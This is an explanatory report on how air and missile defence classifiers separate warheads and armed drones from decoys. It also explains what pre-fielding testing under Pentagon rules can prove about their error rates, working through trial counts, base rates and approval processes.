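# How Reliably Military AI Separates Threats from Decoys, and What Tests Can Prove

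## How sensors and classifiers tell a threat from a decoy

Discrimination, in air and missile defence, means deciding which of several tracked objects is the real threat. The others may be decoys, which are objects or signals that an attacker makes to be mistaken for a real weapon. They may also be launch-associated objects, such as spent stages, fragments and other hardware that travel with a warhead but were not built to deceive. People share the work of discrimination with classifiers, software that assigns each sensed object to a class such as "warhead" or "decoy". Some classifiers follow rules that engineers wrote. Others apply patterns that a machine-learning program extracted from examples, and software of this second kind already steers some weapons in Ukraine.

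The problem of telling warheads from decoys is much older than machine learning. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory has worked on missile defence since the early 1960s. In *Discrimination Performance Requirements for Ballistic Missile Defense*, Weiner and Rocklin (1994) recall that its researchers first asked whether an interceptor could hit a warhead, and soon found it harder to identify the warhead among the decoys. A defence that shoots at decoys may run out of interceptors, and one that mistakes a warhead for a decoy lets the warhead through. Anyone who relies on a classifier needs an estimate of how often it will make each mistake. For nuclear missiles, that estimate has to come from tests and simulations, because nobody has ever faced a real nuclear missile attack.

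Three cases show how much the difficulty varies: a warhead coasting through space among decoys and debris, armed drones flying towards a city among unarmed look-alikes, and a vehicle that may be a dummy, seen from above by a drone's camera.

### What the sensors measure

A long-range ballistic missile burns its engines for a few minutes and then coasts. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) puts this coasting, or midcourse, phase at 20 to 30 minutes for a flight from North Korea to the continental United States. The main American system tries to intercept during this phase, after the missile has released its warhead and whatever else it carried. Gravity accelerates heavy and light objects equally, and space has no air to slow them, so even light objects keep pace with the warhead. Ingwersen and Lemnios (2000) list such objects in *Radars for Ballistic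 Missile Defense Research*: balloon-like replicas, fragments of the launch vehicle, and chaff, which is radar-reflecting material that an attacker scatters to hide the warhead.

Drag ends this equality once the objects enter the atmosphere. It slows an object at a rate of ρv²CA/2m, where ρ is the density of the air, v the speed, C a coefficient that depends on shape, A the frontal area and m the mass. If two objects have the same shape, size and speed but one has a hundredth of the other's mass, the lighter one decelerates a hundred times as fast. This is an excellent test for decoys, but it comes very late. The American Physical Society's panel estimates that the atmosphere strips light decoys away only in the last ten seconds or so before the warhead explodes. A defence that waits until then can protect little more than a city or a base.

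So in space the defence has to examine the objects themselves. The crudest radar measurement is radar cross-section, which is how much of the radar's energy an object scatters back. It is a kind of apparent size, but it depends on shape, material and viewing angle as well as true size, so a small object can have a large cross-section.

A wideband radar can measure an object's length. Its resolution along the line of sight is roughly c/2B, where c is the speed of light and B the bandwidth, so a wider bandwidth separates points that lie closer together. *Wideband Radar for Ballistic Missile Defense and Range-Doppler Imaging of Satellites* (Camp, Mayhan and O'Donnell, 2000) describes ALCOR, a radar that began operating on Kwajalein Atoll in the Pacific in 1970, with a bandwidth of 512 megahertz and a resolution of half a metre. (The formula gives 0.3 metres, but the engineers accepted coarser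 resolution to suppress spurious echoes.) A later radar with twice the bandwidth resolved a quarter of a metre. At these resolutions, a warhead's nose, joints and base return separate echoes. The pattern of echoes along the line of sight, called the range profile, shows the object's length and something of its shape. The American Physical Society gives a warhead's length as about a metre, so half-metre resolution spreads it over only two or three cells. That explains an old complaint about the Long-Range Discrimination Radar in Alaska, repeated in *Space-based Missile Defense* (2026), that the builders saved money by choosing a frequency band, S-band, with about a third of the range resolution that the higher X-band could have offered.

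Rotation can also help distinguish a warhead from a decoy. A surface moving towards a radar returns its echo at a slightly higher frequency, and a body that spins or wobbles adds small rhythmic shifts, called micro-Doppler, to the shift caused by its overall speed. In *On Model, Algorithms, and Experiment for Micro-Doppler-Based Recognition of Ballistic Targets*, Persico, Clemente and colleagues (2017) modelled a warhead as a cone that spins while its axis traces a slow circle, like a leaning top, and other released objects as wobbling. They then classified objects by their frequency patterns in both simulated and real data. Such motion also gives some indication of an object's weight and where that weight sits, which helps because every decoy has to be light compared with a warhead, as Camp and colleagues point out. Designers usually spin a warhead to keep it on course, but Bankman, Rogala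 and Pavek (2001) note that in some missiles it tumbles instead, which can make this clue unreliable.

Infrared sensors detect heat. *Parametric Classification Techniques for Theater Ballistic Missile Defense* (Silberman, 1998) uses their readings to tell a warhead from the attitude control module, a discarded piece of steering hardware. The sensor measures brightness 20 times a second for five seconds, and Silberman reduces the 100 readings to three numbers: the average brightness, the variation relative to that average, and the strongest rhythm between 0.1 and 3 hertz. In clean signals, the warhead is dimmer and steadier than the module, with one rhythm near 0.5 hertz from its slow circling and another near 2.5 hertz from its spin. The module tumbles at less than one cycle a second. With realistic sensor noise added, the slow rhythm seems to vanish in two of the five warhead signals that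 Silberman plots.

Almost none of the reasoning about weight applies to drones, because armed drones and decoys both fly through air under their own power, so the decoys don't fall behind. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed 136 Deployment Against Ukraine* explains that Russia's Gerbera and Parodiya decoys copy the shape or radar signature of the Shahed, the Iranian-designed attack drone. Radar does not measure whether a drone carries explosives, which is the difference that matters. In ABC News' *Operation False Target* (2024), Rosmaryn, a Ukrainian whose small unit shoots at these drones, says the crew learns which kind a drone was only after it is down. Identification had improved a little some months later, when Yurii Ihnat, spokesman for Ukraine's Air Force, said in NV's *Ukrainian troops identify Shahed and fake drones by sound*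 (2025) that people on the ground had learned to recognize decoys by their sound, their look and the way they fly. The two accounts are probably consistent, since people hear and see drones at close range, while radar has to work at long range.

Images of a vehicle from above show its outline, shading and shadow in visible light, warm patches in infrared, and perhaps movement from one frame to the next. A dummy needs to match only the measurements that the overhead sensor takes. Heat and movement help least in telling the two apart when the real vehicle is parked with a cold engine, because it then shows no more of either than the dummy does.

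### Imitation, disguise and debris

CSIS's *Countermeasures, Penetration Aids, and Missile Defense* distinguishes imitation, in which the decoy copies the real warhead, from antisimulation, in which the attacker disguises the warhead to resemble a decoy. Antisimulation is harder for a classifier to handle. Even if a defence knows exactly what a bare warhead looks like, it can't use that knowledge when no object in view looks like one. Weiner and Rocklin add masking, in which the attacker varies or obscures the appearance of every object.

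Separation debris, insulation, bits of unburned fuel and the last rocket stage all travel with the warhead, and the American Physical Society's panel observes that an attacker can also break up that stage deliberately. Debris should have its own class because its shape and motion aren't designed. An engineer can ask what a decoy-maker would try to copy, but that doesn't help with a torn panel, which might tumble like a threat by chance.

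Heavy decoys can match a warhead well but take up payload, while light ones leave more room but match badly. Attackers who choose quantity send traffic decoys, poor copies in numbers large enough to swamp the sensors. Weiner and Rocklin calculate the best choice for an attacker who has room for ten warheads and can replace any of them with ten decoys, against a defence with perfect interceptors and fairly good discrimination. If the defence has only eight interceptors, the most damaging attack uses no decoys. As the number of interceptors rises, so does the share of decoys in the most damaging attack. Experts disagree about how well real decoys work. The American Physical Society's panel regards effective ones as widely available, while CSIS points to a long American and Soviet record of decoys that underperformed in flight tests, including inflatable Soviet ones from 1961 that radar operators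 could distinguish from warheads.

### From detection to the decision to fire

Suppose one of the objects is a real warhead heading for the United States. The American Physical Society describes how the Ground-based Midcourse Defense system, which has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California, would respond. Infrared satellites and forward radars detect the launch within about a minute. After the engines burn out, large radars pick up the group of objects and link successive echoes from each into a track, a running estimate of where it is and where it is going. If no sensor detects an object, the system does not track it or try to intercept it.

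Tracks alone are enough to justify launching an interceptor towards the region where the objects will be. Meanwhile a discrimination radar, if one is in position, measures each object more closely, and software turns the measurements into features like Silberman's three numbers. Even the best radars cannot look closely at every object, so Weiner and Rocklin propose a bulk filter, a coarse first pass that rejects the obvious decoys, accepts the obvious warheads and sends only the doubtful objects to the precise sensor. In their example, with eleven objects and a precise sensor that can handle three, the filter and sensor together do far better than either alone when interceptors are few.

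The classifier next combines an object's features into a score, which is higher the more the object resembles a warhead. The defence can then set a threshold and engage every object that scores above it. Silberman describes another method for shorter-range missiles that carry a single warhead. Since only one object can be the warhead, the defence designates the one with the highest score.

The final sorting takes place aboard the kill vehicle, a small craft that each interceptor releases to destroy the target by colliding with it. The vehicle's infrared sensor detects the objects as points of light about a minute before impact and cannot make out their shapes until the final few seconds. An onboard computer compares the sensor data with stored information about the warhead's expected appearance, adds any data sent from the ground, picks an object and steers the vehicle into it. Afterwards,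 operators use radars and satellites to try to establish whether the right object broke up.

Air defence against drones follows the same outline at lower speed. *Evaluation of the Safety Risks in Developing and Implementing Automated Battle Management* (Cruz, Hoopes and colleagues, 2021) divides any such engagement into four stages: sense, communicate, engage and assess the kill. A classifier may be used at any of these stages, which is one reason readers learn so little from being told only that a system "uses AI".

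### Written rules and learned patterns

A rule-based classifier follows rules written by engineers. A common example from radar, cell-averaging constant false alarm rate, averages the signal in the cells around a point and reports a detection if the signal at that point exceeds the average by a set factor. Anyone can read the rule and work out where it will fail. With a learned classifier, nobody writes the rule. A training program adjusts the classifier's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels on a set of examples. A neural network may hold millions of these numbers, so its rule can't simply be read. Silberman's method falls between the two, because an engineer chooses the features by hand but statistics over many example signatures set the boundaries between classes.

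*Detecting radar targets swarms in range profiles* (2026) compares the two approaches on the simpler task of detecting targets. A neural network trained on a baseline set of examples did worse than the classical rule. After the researchers added other kinds of example, including empty profiles and signals of reduced bandwidth, the network clearly beat the rule overall, though the rule still found more targets when echoes were faint. Which approach did better in this comparison depended largely on the training data.

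That data is scarce for warheads. Silberman explains that field measurements are believable but narrow, because intelligence radars collect them from ideal positions with better equipment than a warship carries, and each test shows one version of one missile. Simulation can supply any number of signatures for any conditions, as long as the underlying model is right. Engineers usually check a simulation against the few real measurements, then train the classifier on simulated data. For aircraft and drones, outsiders also lack a common public benchmark for recognising what a military target intends, according to *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction* (2026), which classifies aerial targets by their motion and computed radar cross-sections. Each study builds its own dataset, so nobody can properly compare the results.

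Public information about which systems are in service is patchy, and it is best for drones. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) still described Russia and Ukraine as racing to develop drones with machine learning. A year later, UNITED24 Media (2026) reported that the Ukrainian company SkyFall was showing an interceptor drone, the P1-SUN Long. SkyFall said that Ukrainian forces were already using it and that it had dozens of confirmed interceptions of Shahed-type drones. The P1-SUN Long definitely uses machine learning, as DroneXL (2026) reports that it was trained on more than 10,000 videos of real interceptions. In another Ukrainian interceptor, described in Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator*, a person chooses the target and the software recognises it again on the final approach.

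Neither report says the software can tell an armed drone from a decoy. At SkyFall's demonstration, the target was a lightweight replica of a Shahed, and the system promptly marked it for attack, as intended. This also shows that recognising a Shahed's shape is different from telling a real one from a decoy. The analyst Bendett told the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) that machine learning "could eventually" separate real drones from fake ones by size, motor sound and flight pattern.

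It is harder to tell whether other systems use machine learning. Ukraine's Sky Fortress network listens for drones with about 14,000 acoustic sensors. NATO (2026) says it combines sound triangulation with artificial intelligence, but does not make clear whether the software learned from recordings. In Euromaidan Press' *One radar to rule them all*, the maker of the CD-T10, a Ukrainian radar still in trials, says that algorithms filter out birds by their radar size, speed and movement, which either hand-written or learned rules could do. The American kill vehicle's comparison with stored information sounds like template matching, but whether any part of it came from machine learning is not publicly known. A New York Times report by Maria Varenikova, reposted by JL (2026), states that AI systems in Ukraine can identify enemy vehicles on their own. Public data on how often such systems mistake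 dummies for real vehicles is hard to find.

### Misses, false alarms and the threshold

A classifier of this kind can be wrong in two ways. Its miss rate is the share of real threats that it labels harmless, and its false alarm rate is the share of harmless objects and decoys that it labels threats. Accuracy, the overall share of right answers, combines the two and can mislead badly. In a group of one warhead and 19 decoys, software that calls everything a decoy is 95% accurate even though it misses the warhead.

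Even a classifier that flags 95% of warheads and only 5% of decoys would be right about a flagged object only half the time in the same group of one warhead and 19 decoys. On average, it would flag 0.95 warheads and 0.95 decoys (5% of 19). The classifier can be working as specified and still give this result, because a flag is 19 times as likely for a warhead as for a decoy, but decoys outnumber warheads 19 to one. Statisticians call the share of real threats in the group the base rate, and testing the classifier alone cannot reveal it.

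Moving the threshold changes both error rates at once, in opposite directions. Weiner and Rocklin model the scores of warheads and of decoys as two bell curves of equal width and measure discrimination by a single number, k, the distance between the peaks divided by the standard deviation. At k = 0 the classifier is guessing. The classifier with 95% and 5% has a k of about 3.3, and with that value fixed the model gives these results for one warhead and 19 decoys:

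| Miss rate | False alarm rate | Decoys flagged, on average | All objects flagged, on average | Share of flagged objects that are the warhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17% | 1% | 0.2 | 1.0 | 81% |
| 5% | 5% | 0.95 | 1.9 | 50% |
| 1% | 17% | 3.2 | 4.2 | 24% |
| 0.1% | 42% | 8.0 | 9.0 | 11% |

Each row shows the same classifier at a different setting. The choice of setting depends on how much harm a miss would do and how many interceptors are in the silos. The American Physical Society expects the midcourse system to fire four or five interceptors at each object that it cannot rule out. At a miss rate of 1%, the system would fire 17 to 21 of the 44 interceptors against a single missile. At 0.1%, it would fire nearly all of them. Firing only at the highest-scoring object uses fewer interceptors, but under the same assumptions that object is the warhead only about nine times in ten.

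To miss fewer warheads without firing at more decoys, a defence needs a higher k, which comes from better sensors or from combining several. In Weiner and Rocklin's standard case of one warhead and ten decoys, a defence that accepts a one-in-ten chance of missing the warhead needs on average about seven shots at k = 1, three at k = 2 and just over one at k = 3, if its interceptors never fail. Better sensors can raise k only so far, because the objects themselves vary, and even a perfect sensor can't fully separate warheads from good decoys whose characteristics overlap with theirs. For the same reason, discrimination never reaches the low error rates of plain detection. Radar engineers understand random noise well enough to hold false detections to one in a hundred million, but nobody understands an enemy's decoys that well.

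Drone raids have quite different base rates. Ihnat told Radio Liberty that armed drones and decoys were evenly split, according to Romanenko's *Ukrainian Air Force reveals tactics of Russian drone attacks on Ukraine* (2025), and on another occasion told UNITED24 Media that about 60% were armed. British officials quoted by The Washington Times (2024) thought that up to 60% of the drones launched in November 2024 might have been decoys. These are all estimates, and Ukraine's published totals often combine the two types, as in the count of 433 drones in NV's *Russia attacks Ukraine with 433 drones, 64 of them jet-powered* (2026). For one night in December 2025, the Institute for Science and International Security's *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* counts 400 strike drones among 635 launches. The classifier from the example would flag 380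 of those armed drones and about 12 of the others, so 97% of its flags would be right. It would also label the remaining 20 armed drones harmless.

The sensible threshold also depends on how much a shot costs. UNITED24 Media's *Russia Sends Hundreds of Drones and Missiles at Ukraine a Day*, from December 2026, puts the cost of a Patriot interceptor at $5 million and that of a Shahed at $100,000. A crew with only Patriots therefore has good reason to demand a high score before it fires, while one with cheap interceptor drones can afford to shoot at nearly everything.

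Many classifiers also output a confidence, such as "80% likely to be a warhead". A classifier is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Among all objects rated 80%, about eight in ten should turn out to be warheads. Calibration is easily lost when the mix of objects differs from the training data. If a developer trains the example classifier on equal numbers of warheads and decoys, 95% of the objects it flags in that mix are warheads, and it may correctly report 95% confidence. If it then faces one warhead and 19 decoys, "95%" on the screen will mislead an officer, because the correct figure is 50%, even though the classifier still detects the same share of warheads and mistakes the same share of decoys for warheads.

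That is a mild case of distribution shift, a difference between the data used to train or test a classifier and the data it receives in use. The mix of objects, the viewing angle, the sensor noise or the objects themselves can change. Silberman describes one way to prepare for this. If the defence will know the viewing angle and the time left before impact, engineers can build a separate classifier for each combination, six in the example, and each will probably outperform a single general one. The drawback is that the general classifier is more robust when conditions change.

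A shift is hardest to notice when the meaning of a label changes. Russia designed the Gerbera as a cheap decoy. The Kyiv Independent's *Russia adapts decoy drone for one-way attacks*, from November 2026, cites Ukrainian military intelligence as saying that an enlarged version now carries a 25-kilogram warhead and can fly 1,200 kilometres. Software that labels anything Gerbera-shaped harmless would misclassify the armed version but still score perfectly on test data from the year before.

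## The case that testing before fielding can establish reliability

The Pentagon's test community, the officials and engineers who try out weapons before troops get them, argues that testing can show how reliable a neural network is, even though nobody can read the numbers inside it to find out where it will fail. Armies have long judged a batch of shells by firing a random sample. From the share of duds in the sample, testers can estimate the most duds the rest could plausibly contain, without examining the fuzes.

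According to this argument, testers can establish a classifier's reliability by first defining the mission, including which threats and decoys the system will face and in what weather. They draw test cases from those conditions and keep them from the developer, so that nobody can tune the classifier to them. They test the software alone, then the whole weapon with its sensors and crew. Finally, they report the error rates and the uncertainty due to the limited number of trials. The argument is appealing because it requires no theory of how the classifier works, so people should draw the same conclusion from the same results whether or not they trust neural networks.

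The fullest official version of this case is the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024). It was issued by the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose staff Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut in 2025. The office oversees trials with real users under realistic conditions, known as operational testing, to judge whether a system works for its mission. The manual explicitly covers missile defence and concentrates on supervised learning, in which software learns from labelled examples, as most threat classifiers do. It therefore applies to a network that sorts warheads from decoys. Until test procedures mature, it excludes reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) and generative AI, such as a chatbot that summarises the radar picture for an officer.

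### Four sets of data

Under the manual, a programme keeps four sets of data. The developer fits the classifier's internal numbers to the training set, which can mix real and simulated examples and is never used to grade the classifier. A validation set from the same population lets the developer compare versions and adjust settings, such as the size of the network. Developers and testers both hold a copy of the test set so that they evaluate the finished classifier consistently.

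The argument depends mostly on the independent test set, which the developer never sees and which shares no examples with the other three sets. Testers build it from existing scenarios, such as those that defence planners use, and allow for spurious or faulty inputs. The set should include some examples that resemble the training data and some out-of-distribution samples, meaning examples of a kind that the classifier did not train on. For a drone classifier trained on summer footage, these could include footage with snow.

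Secret test examples can still be unrealistic. Warhead data is so scarce that developer and tester may both have to rely on simulation, which the manual allows. If they use the same simulation and it gets the flicker of a tumbling warhead wrong, the independent test set will repeat the error and the classifier will pass. The manual partly addresses this by requiring testers to record where the data came from and which parts are synthetic, so a careful reader of the test plan could at least spot the common source. Simulations that supplement live tests also need accreditation, an official finding that they are accurate enough for a stated use.

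Testers must also decide what makes a test adequate. They can measure how far the test set differs from the training set, since a test full of near-copies of the training data proves little. They can also compare the test set with the operational environment to find missing combinations. For example, a test set might include tumbling warheads and chaff but no warhead tumbling through chaff. The manual gives these measures as examples and sets no minimum score for either.

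It does ask every test plan for measures such as accuracy, precision and recall. Recall is the share of real threats that the classifier flags, so it equals one minus the miss rate. Precision is the share of flagged objects that are threats. It depends on the mix of threats and decoys, as the earlier example of one warhead and 19 decoys showed, so a reported precision means little unless the plan also gives the mix.

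### From the model to the weapon

A model that passes tests on its own can still fail inside a weapon. Engineers may have to compress a network to fit the small computer aboard an interceptor, and testers have to check whether that changes its outputs. Because an operator who trusts a classifier too much can make a tolerable error rate unacceptable, testers also study whether operators can predict what the system will do and whether they notice when it leaves its operating envelope, the range of conditions in which tests have shown it to work.

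Live-fire testing, which examines whether a system survives and whether it destroys its target, covers deliberate attacks. Testers must try evasion, in which an attacker manipulates the classifier's input to cause a wrong answer, and poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training or test data. They must also try interrogating the system and extracting information from it. Decoys, whether made of foil or plywood, are a physical form of evasion. Poisoning could also affect missile defence, because some of the field data on foreign missiles comes from intelligence radars that track test flights, and the country launching the missile controls what those radars can observe. The manual doesn't specify how many attacks to try, how strong they should be or who should design them.

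The classifier comes with two short documents, a data card and a model card. The data card describes where a dataset came from, how people labelled it and what it is for. The model card gives the classifier's intended uses, its limits and its measured performance under various conditions. Ideally, an officer could look up whether anyone had tested the classifier at night or against the type of decoy now overhead.

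Testing continues after troops receive the system. The programme manager must set criteria that trigger new tests, and the programme needs a plan to detect changes in the system's design or surroundings. Testers help to detect data drift, a gradual change in the sensor data, and to provide a way to restore an earlier version if a new one performs badly. They may also enlarge the independent test set over time, though the manual does not require it. A programme that did all this would have a decent chance of noticing that some Gerbera drones now carried warheads, if someone examined the wreckage and reported the findings.

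### What the developmental testers concede

Developmental testing comes earlier, while engineers are still designing the system, to find faults and check specifications. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) sharply distinguishes learned software from AI that follows written rules, which it treats as "just software" that testers can evaluate with standard methods. How testers should evaluate a fielded discriminator therefore depends on whether it uses machine learning, which outsiders often cannot find out.

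The guidebook concedes that traditional comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many learned components. Their outputs are hard to predict, and a small change in the input can alter them. Some models are opaque and have too many parameters to explore, and their behaviour depends in complicated ways on the training data. Developers also tend to keep changing the software during testing.

Part of this concession does not weaken the sampling argument. A random sample never required testers to cover every possible input, just as nobody fires every shell in a batch to test it. But the developmental testers also write that these factors undermine their ability to generalise from particular tests. If a slight change of viewing angle can flip the answer, a success at one angle is weak evidence about the next. A random sample still gives an unbiased estimate of average performance over the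 angles in the population it came from, but no assurance about any others.

The guidebook recommends ways to work around this limit. Test teams should join a project at the start, while they can still influence the design and the plan for using it. They can add formal methods, which are mathematical proofs about software. Such a proof might show that no disturbance below a certain size changes the answer for a given image. Test teams should also insist on testable requirements, such as "misses at most 5% of warheads under the listed conditions, shown with 95% confidence" rather than "reliably rejects decoys". A statistician can then work out how many trials the programme needs.

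### How many trials are enough

Manual 5000.101 sets neither a number of trials nor a level of confidence. Once someone has chosen a standard, the simplest calculation assumes a test without a single failure. Suppose the classifier answers correctly on a random threat with probability p. The chance of n correct answers in a row is then pⁿ. A sceptic thinks that p is no higher than some value R, say 90%. If the sceptic is right, the chance of a perfect run is at most Rⁿ. To reject the sceptic's view with confidence C, the testers need a run long enough that

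Rⁿ ≤ 1 − C

Taking logarithms gives n ln(R) ≤ ln(1 − C). Since R is below one, ln(R) is negative, and dividing by it reverses the inequality:

n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

To show 90% reliability at 90% confidence, testers need 22 successes with no failures, because ln(0.1)/ln(0.9) is 21.9. If they allow one failure, the calculation must also include the chance of exactly one failure, so they need more trials.

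| Reliability to show | Confidence | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 22 | 38 |
| 95% | 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 90% | 230 | 388 |

A 90% confidence level in this table means that a classifier no better than the standard would have at most a one-in-ten chance of passing the test by luck. This confidence level describes the test and is unrelated to the probability a classifier may show on a screen, such as "80% likely to be a warhead."

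Misses and false alarms need separate trials. To show with 95% confidence that each rate is below 5%, testers need 59 real threats and 59 decoys or harmless objects, and the system must make no errors on any of them. For a camera that sorts vehicles from dummies, this takes a few days. For a system that identifies warheads in space, live shots can't provide enough trials, because nobody flies 59 intercept tests of one software version, let alone 230.

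The test is also hard for good classifiers to pass. One that is right 95% of the time has only about a one-in-three chance of completing 22 trials without an error (0.95²² = 0.32). To have a 90% chance of passing, a classifier must be right about 99.5% of the time. A developer who has promised one that is right 90% of the time therefore has to build something far better, or persuade the customer to pay for a longer test that allows some failures.

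### What the formula takes for granted

The formula assumes that the trials are independent. Silberman's infrared sensor takes 100 readings of an object in five seconds, but if the object is an easy one, all 100 readings are easy, so they amount to one trial. Survey statisticians have a correction for when looks are only partly correlated. If testers take m looks at each object and the correlation between looks is ρ, then n looks are equivalent to about n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. Suppose a camera watches ten drone flights and the classifier judges each flight 20 times, with a correlation of 0.5. The 200 judgements are equivalent to about 19 independent trials, too few to show even 90% reliability at 90% confidence. A test report that cites thousands of images should therefore also give the number of separate objects, flights and days they came from.

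The system also has to stay the same, because successes recorded before the developer retrains the network came from a different network. Repeated attempts also make a lucky pass more likely. A classifier that is right exactly 90% of the time has about a 10% chance of a perfect run of 22. If the developer submits ten such versions, each facing fresh trials, the chance that at least one passes is about 65%, even though that version is no better than the others. Testers can count every attempt or demand a longer run from later versions. Reusing the same secret test set is worse, because each result gives the developer a hint about what is in it. This is a good reason to enlarge the set, as the manual allows.

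Finally, the trials must match the conditions of use. Suppose that one warhead in ten tumbles, and that the classifier misses every one that does. If testers draw 59 warheads at random from the true mix, the chance that none of them tumbles is about 0.2%, so the test will almost certainly expose the fault. If they test only warheads that don't tumble, the classifier can pass any number of trials and still miss a tenth of real warheads. The assumption that trials match the conditions of use is the hardest to defend, because the enemy chooses part of the mix.

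### Making a few trials go further

Designed experiments let testers learn more from each trial. Suppose five factors might affect a classifier: viewing angle, decoy type, sensor noise, spacing between objects and the sun's position. With two settings for each, there are 32 combinations. Testing a well-chosen 16 of them is enough to estimate the effect of each factor and the interaction between each pair, as long as interactions among three or more are negligible. Every trial contributes to every estimate, because each factor is at one setting in eight trials and at the other setting in the remaining eight. Testers who changed one factor at a time would need 48 trials to estimate the five main effects as precisely, and they would learn nothing about the interactions.

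This works best if testers record the classifier's score as well as whether it was right. The zero-failure formula counts a warhead that barely clears the threshold as a success, but an engineer will want to know how close it came. The manual also mentions combinatorial testing, which steps systematically through combinations of inputs. Both methods are better at finding where a classifier is weak than at proving an overall error rate, because they give rare conditions as many trials as common ones. To get an overall figure, testers have to weight the results by how often they expect each condition to occur in use.

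Bayesian pooling can reduce the number of live trials needed by adding evidence from other sources. The testers start with a probability distribution for the classifier's reliability and update it after each result. If they begin by treating every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely, then after n successes without a failure, the probability that reliability exceeds R is 1 − Rⁿ⁺¹. They then need 21 successes to be 90% confident that reliability exceeds 90%, almost the same number as before. They need fewer live trials if they also count earlier tests or simulations as partial trials. Suppose the classifier has passed 200 simulated engagements without an error. If the testers count each as a twentieth of a live trial, they need 11 live successes. If they count each as a tenth, they need one.

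The 200 simulated runs do not show which of these weights is right. The choice depends on how faithfully the simulation reproduces real sensors and decoys, which accreditation is meant to determine. Bayesian methods make the weight explicit, so a reviewer can ask how the conclusion would change with another value. For warheads, any claim of high reliability will depend largely on that weight.

### Who approves what

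In this process, officials approve the system's test plans and the weapon that contains the classifier, but none of them certifies that the classifier itself works. The manual's paragraph on certifications only makes the programme manager responsible for completing those that other rules require.

| Step | Who is responsible |
|---|---|
| Developmental test strategy for certain major programmes | Under Secretary for Research and Engineering |
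| Operational and live-fire test plans for programmes under oversight | Operational test office |
| Required certifications | Programme manager |
| Approval of certain autonomous weapons before formal development | Under Secretaries for Policy and for Research and Engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Second approval before fielding | Under Secretaries for Policy and for Acquisition and Sustainment, and the Vice Chairman |

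The last two rows come from the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. Testing must give sufficient confidence that either kind will work against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". The directive's definition of a failure lists decoys as a possible cause.

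The senior officials' review concentrates on the risk of shooting at the wrong object, because the directive defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still meeting the mission. A missed warhead also matters, but mainly to the testers who judge whether the weapon is effective. The directive makes the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, but it doesn't state any.

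Many defensive systems do not need the two senior approvals. The directive exempts weapons that defend bases, ships and other crewed platforms against objects such as missiles and drones in urgent or saturation attacks, provided that an operator can intervene. Attackers use decoys to produce such saturation. These weapons still need testing, and the programme must document why the exemption applies. Semi-autonomous weapons are also exempt, and whether a weapon counts as semi-autonomous can depend on how troops use it. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of Anduril's Altius drones, which could apparently carry out a whole attack alone but reportedly wait for an operator's decision. The same classifier could therefore need senior review in one weapon but not in another.

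Weapons that do need senior approval must be reviewed again if their algorithms, their targets or the expected enemy countermeasures change substantially. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the process in urgent cases. A legislative provision summarised by the Emerging Technology Observatory would require the Pentagon to tell Congress about each waiver within 30 days. Outsiders can't check how the reviews turn out. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that a Pentagon spokesperson said the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon.

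Some evidence suggests that practice lags behind the rules. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials from ten military AI projects, some of them meant to identify targets. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that officials from three of the projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. Officials from four said their project's requirements did not align with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and ten is a small sample of more than 300, so these answers can't establish how common the problem is. But they show that a programme manager may reach the design stage without the monitoring plan that retesting depends on.

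Allied rules put similar weight on human responsibility. The Cove, an Australian Army website, quotes the British standard as "appropriate human oversight", from a Ministry of Defence publication of November 2024. NATO's principles, revised in July 2024, call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care". Like the American directive, these phrases don't give testers an error rate to measure.

### The rules in late 2026

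The American rules are changing. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09. It also gave defence and intelligence agencies 120 days to submit standard methods for testing national-security AI. Those deadlines fell in early September and early October. A week after the signing, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth about the danger of a revision that compressed testing and asked what would offset the risks (Gallego, 2026). In July, Just Security's article still described the update as pending, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued it since. The memorandum doesn't mention Manual 5000.101, but it orders the Pentagon to bring all relevant guidance into line, so the manual may change too.

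The Pentagon is also changing who does the testing. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* identifies a new office for unmanned systems as the one to watch for developmental testing, and a joint task force as the one to watch for operational testing, training and deployment. A Senate bill would give a new robotics command its own authority over operational tests. These arrangements could bring testers closer to the troops who will use the weapons, but they would also have one organisation evaluate systems that it is eager to deploy. The argument for testing depends on testers being free to reject a system.

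Hegseth has already shortened the approval process for defences against drones. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes his memorandum of 28 September, and Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that he issued a corrected copy in November. Under the memorandum, the armed services may not repeat a weapons safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. Approvers must use test results that another service has already accepted, and must grant interim approval when testing indicates low or manageable risk. Reusing results is statistically sound if the system and the conditions are the same. The memorandum refers to commanders who face "the same threat", but a classifier that passed its tests over open farmland may have to identify the same drones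 above a busy port, with gulls, cranes and helicopters in view. The earlier trials are weak evidence of how often it will mistake those for an attack.

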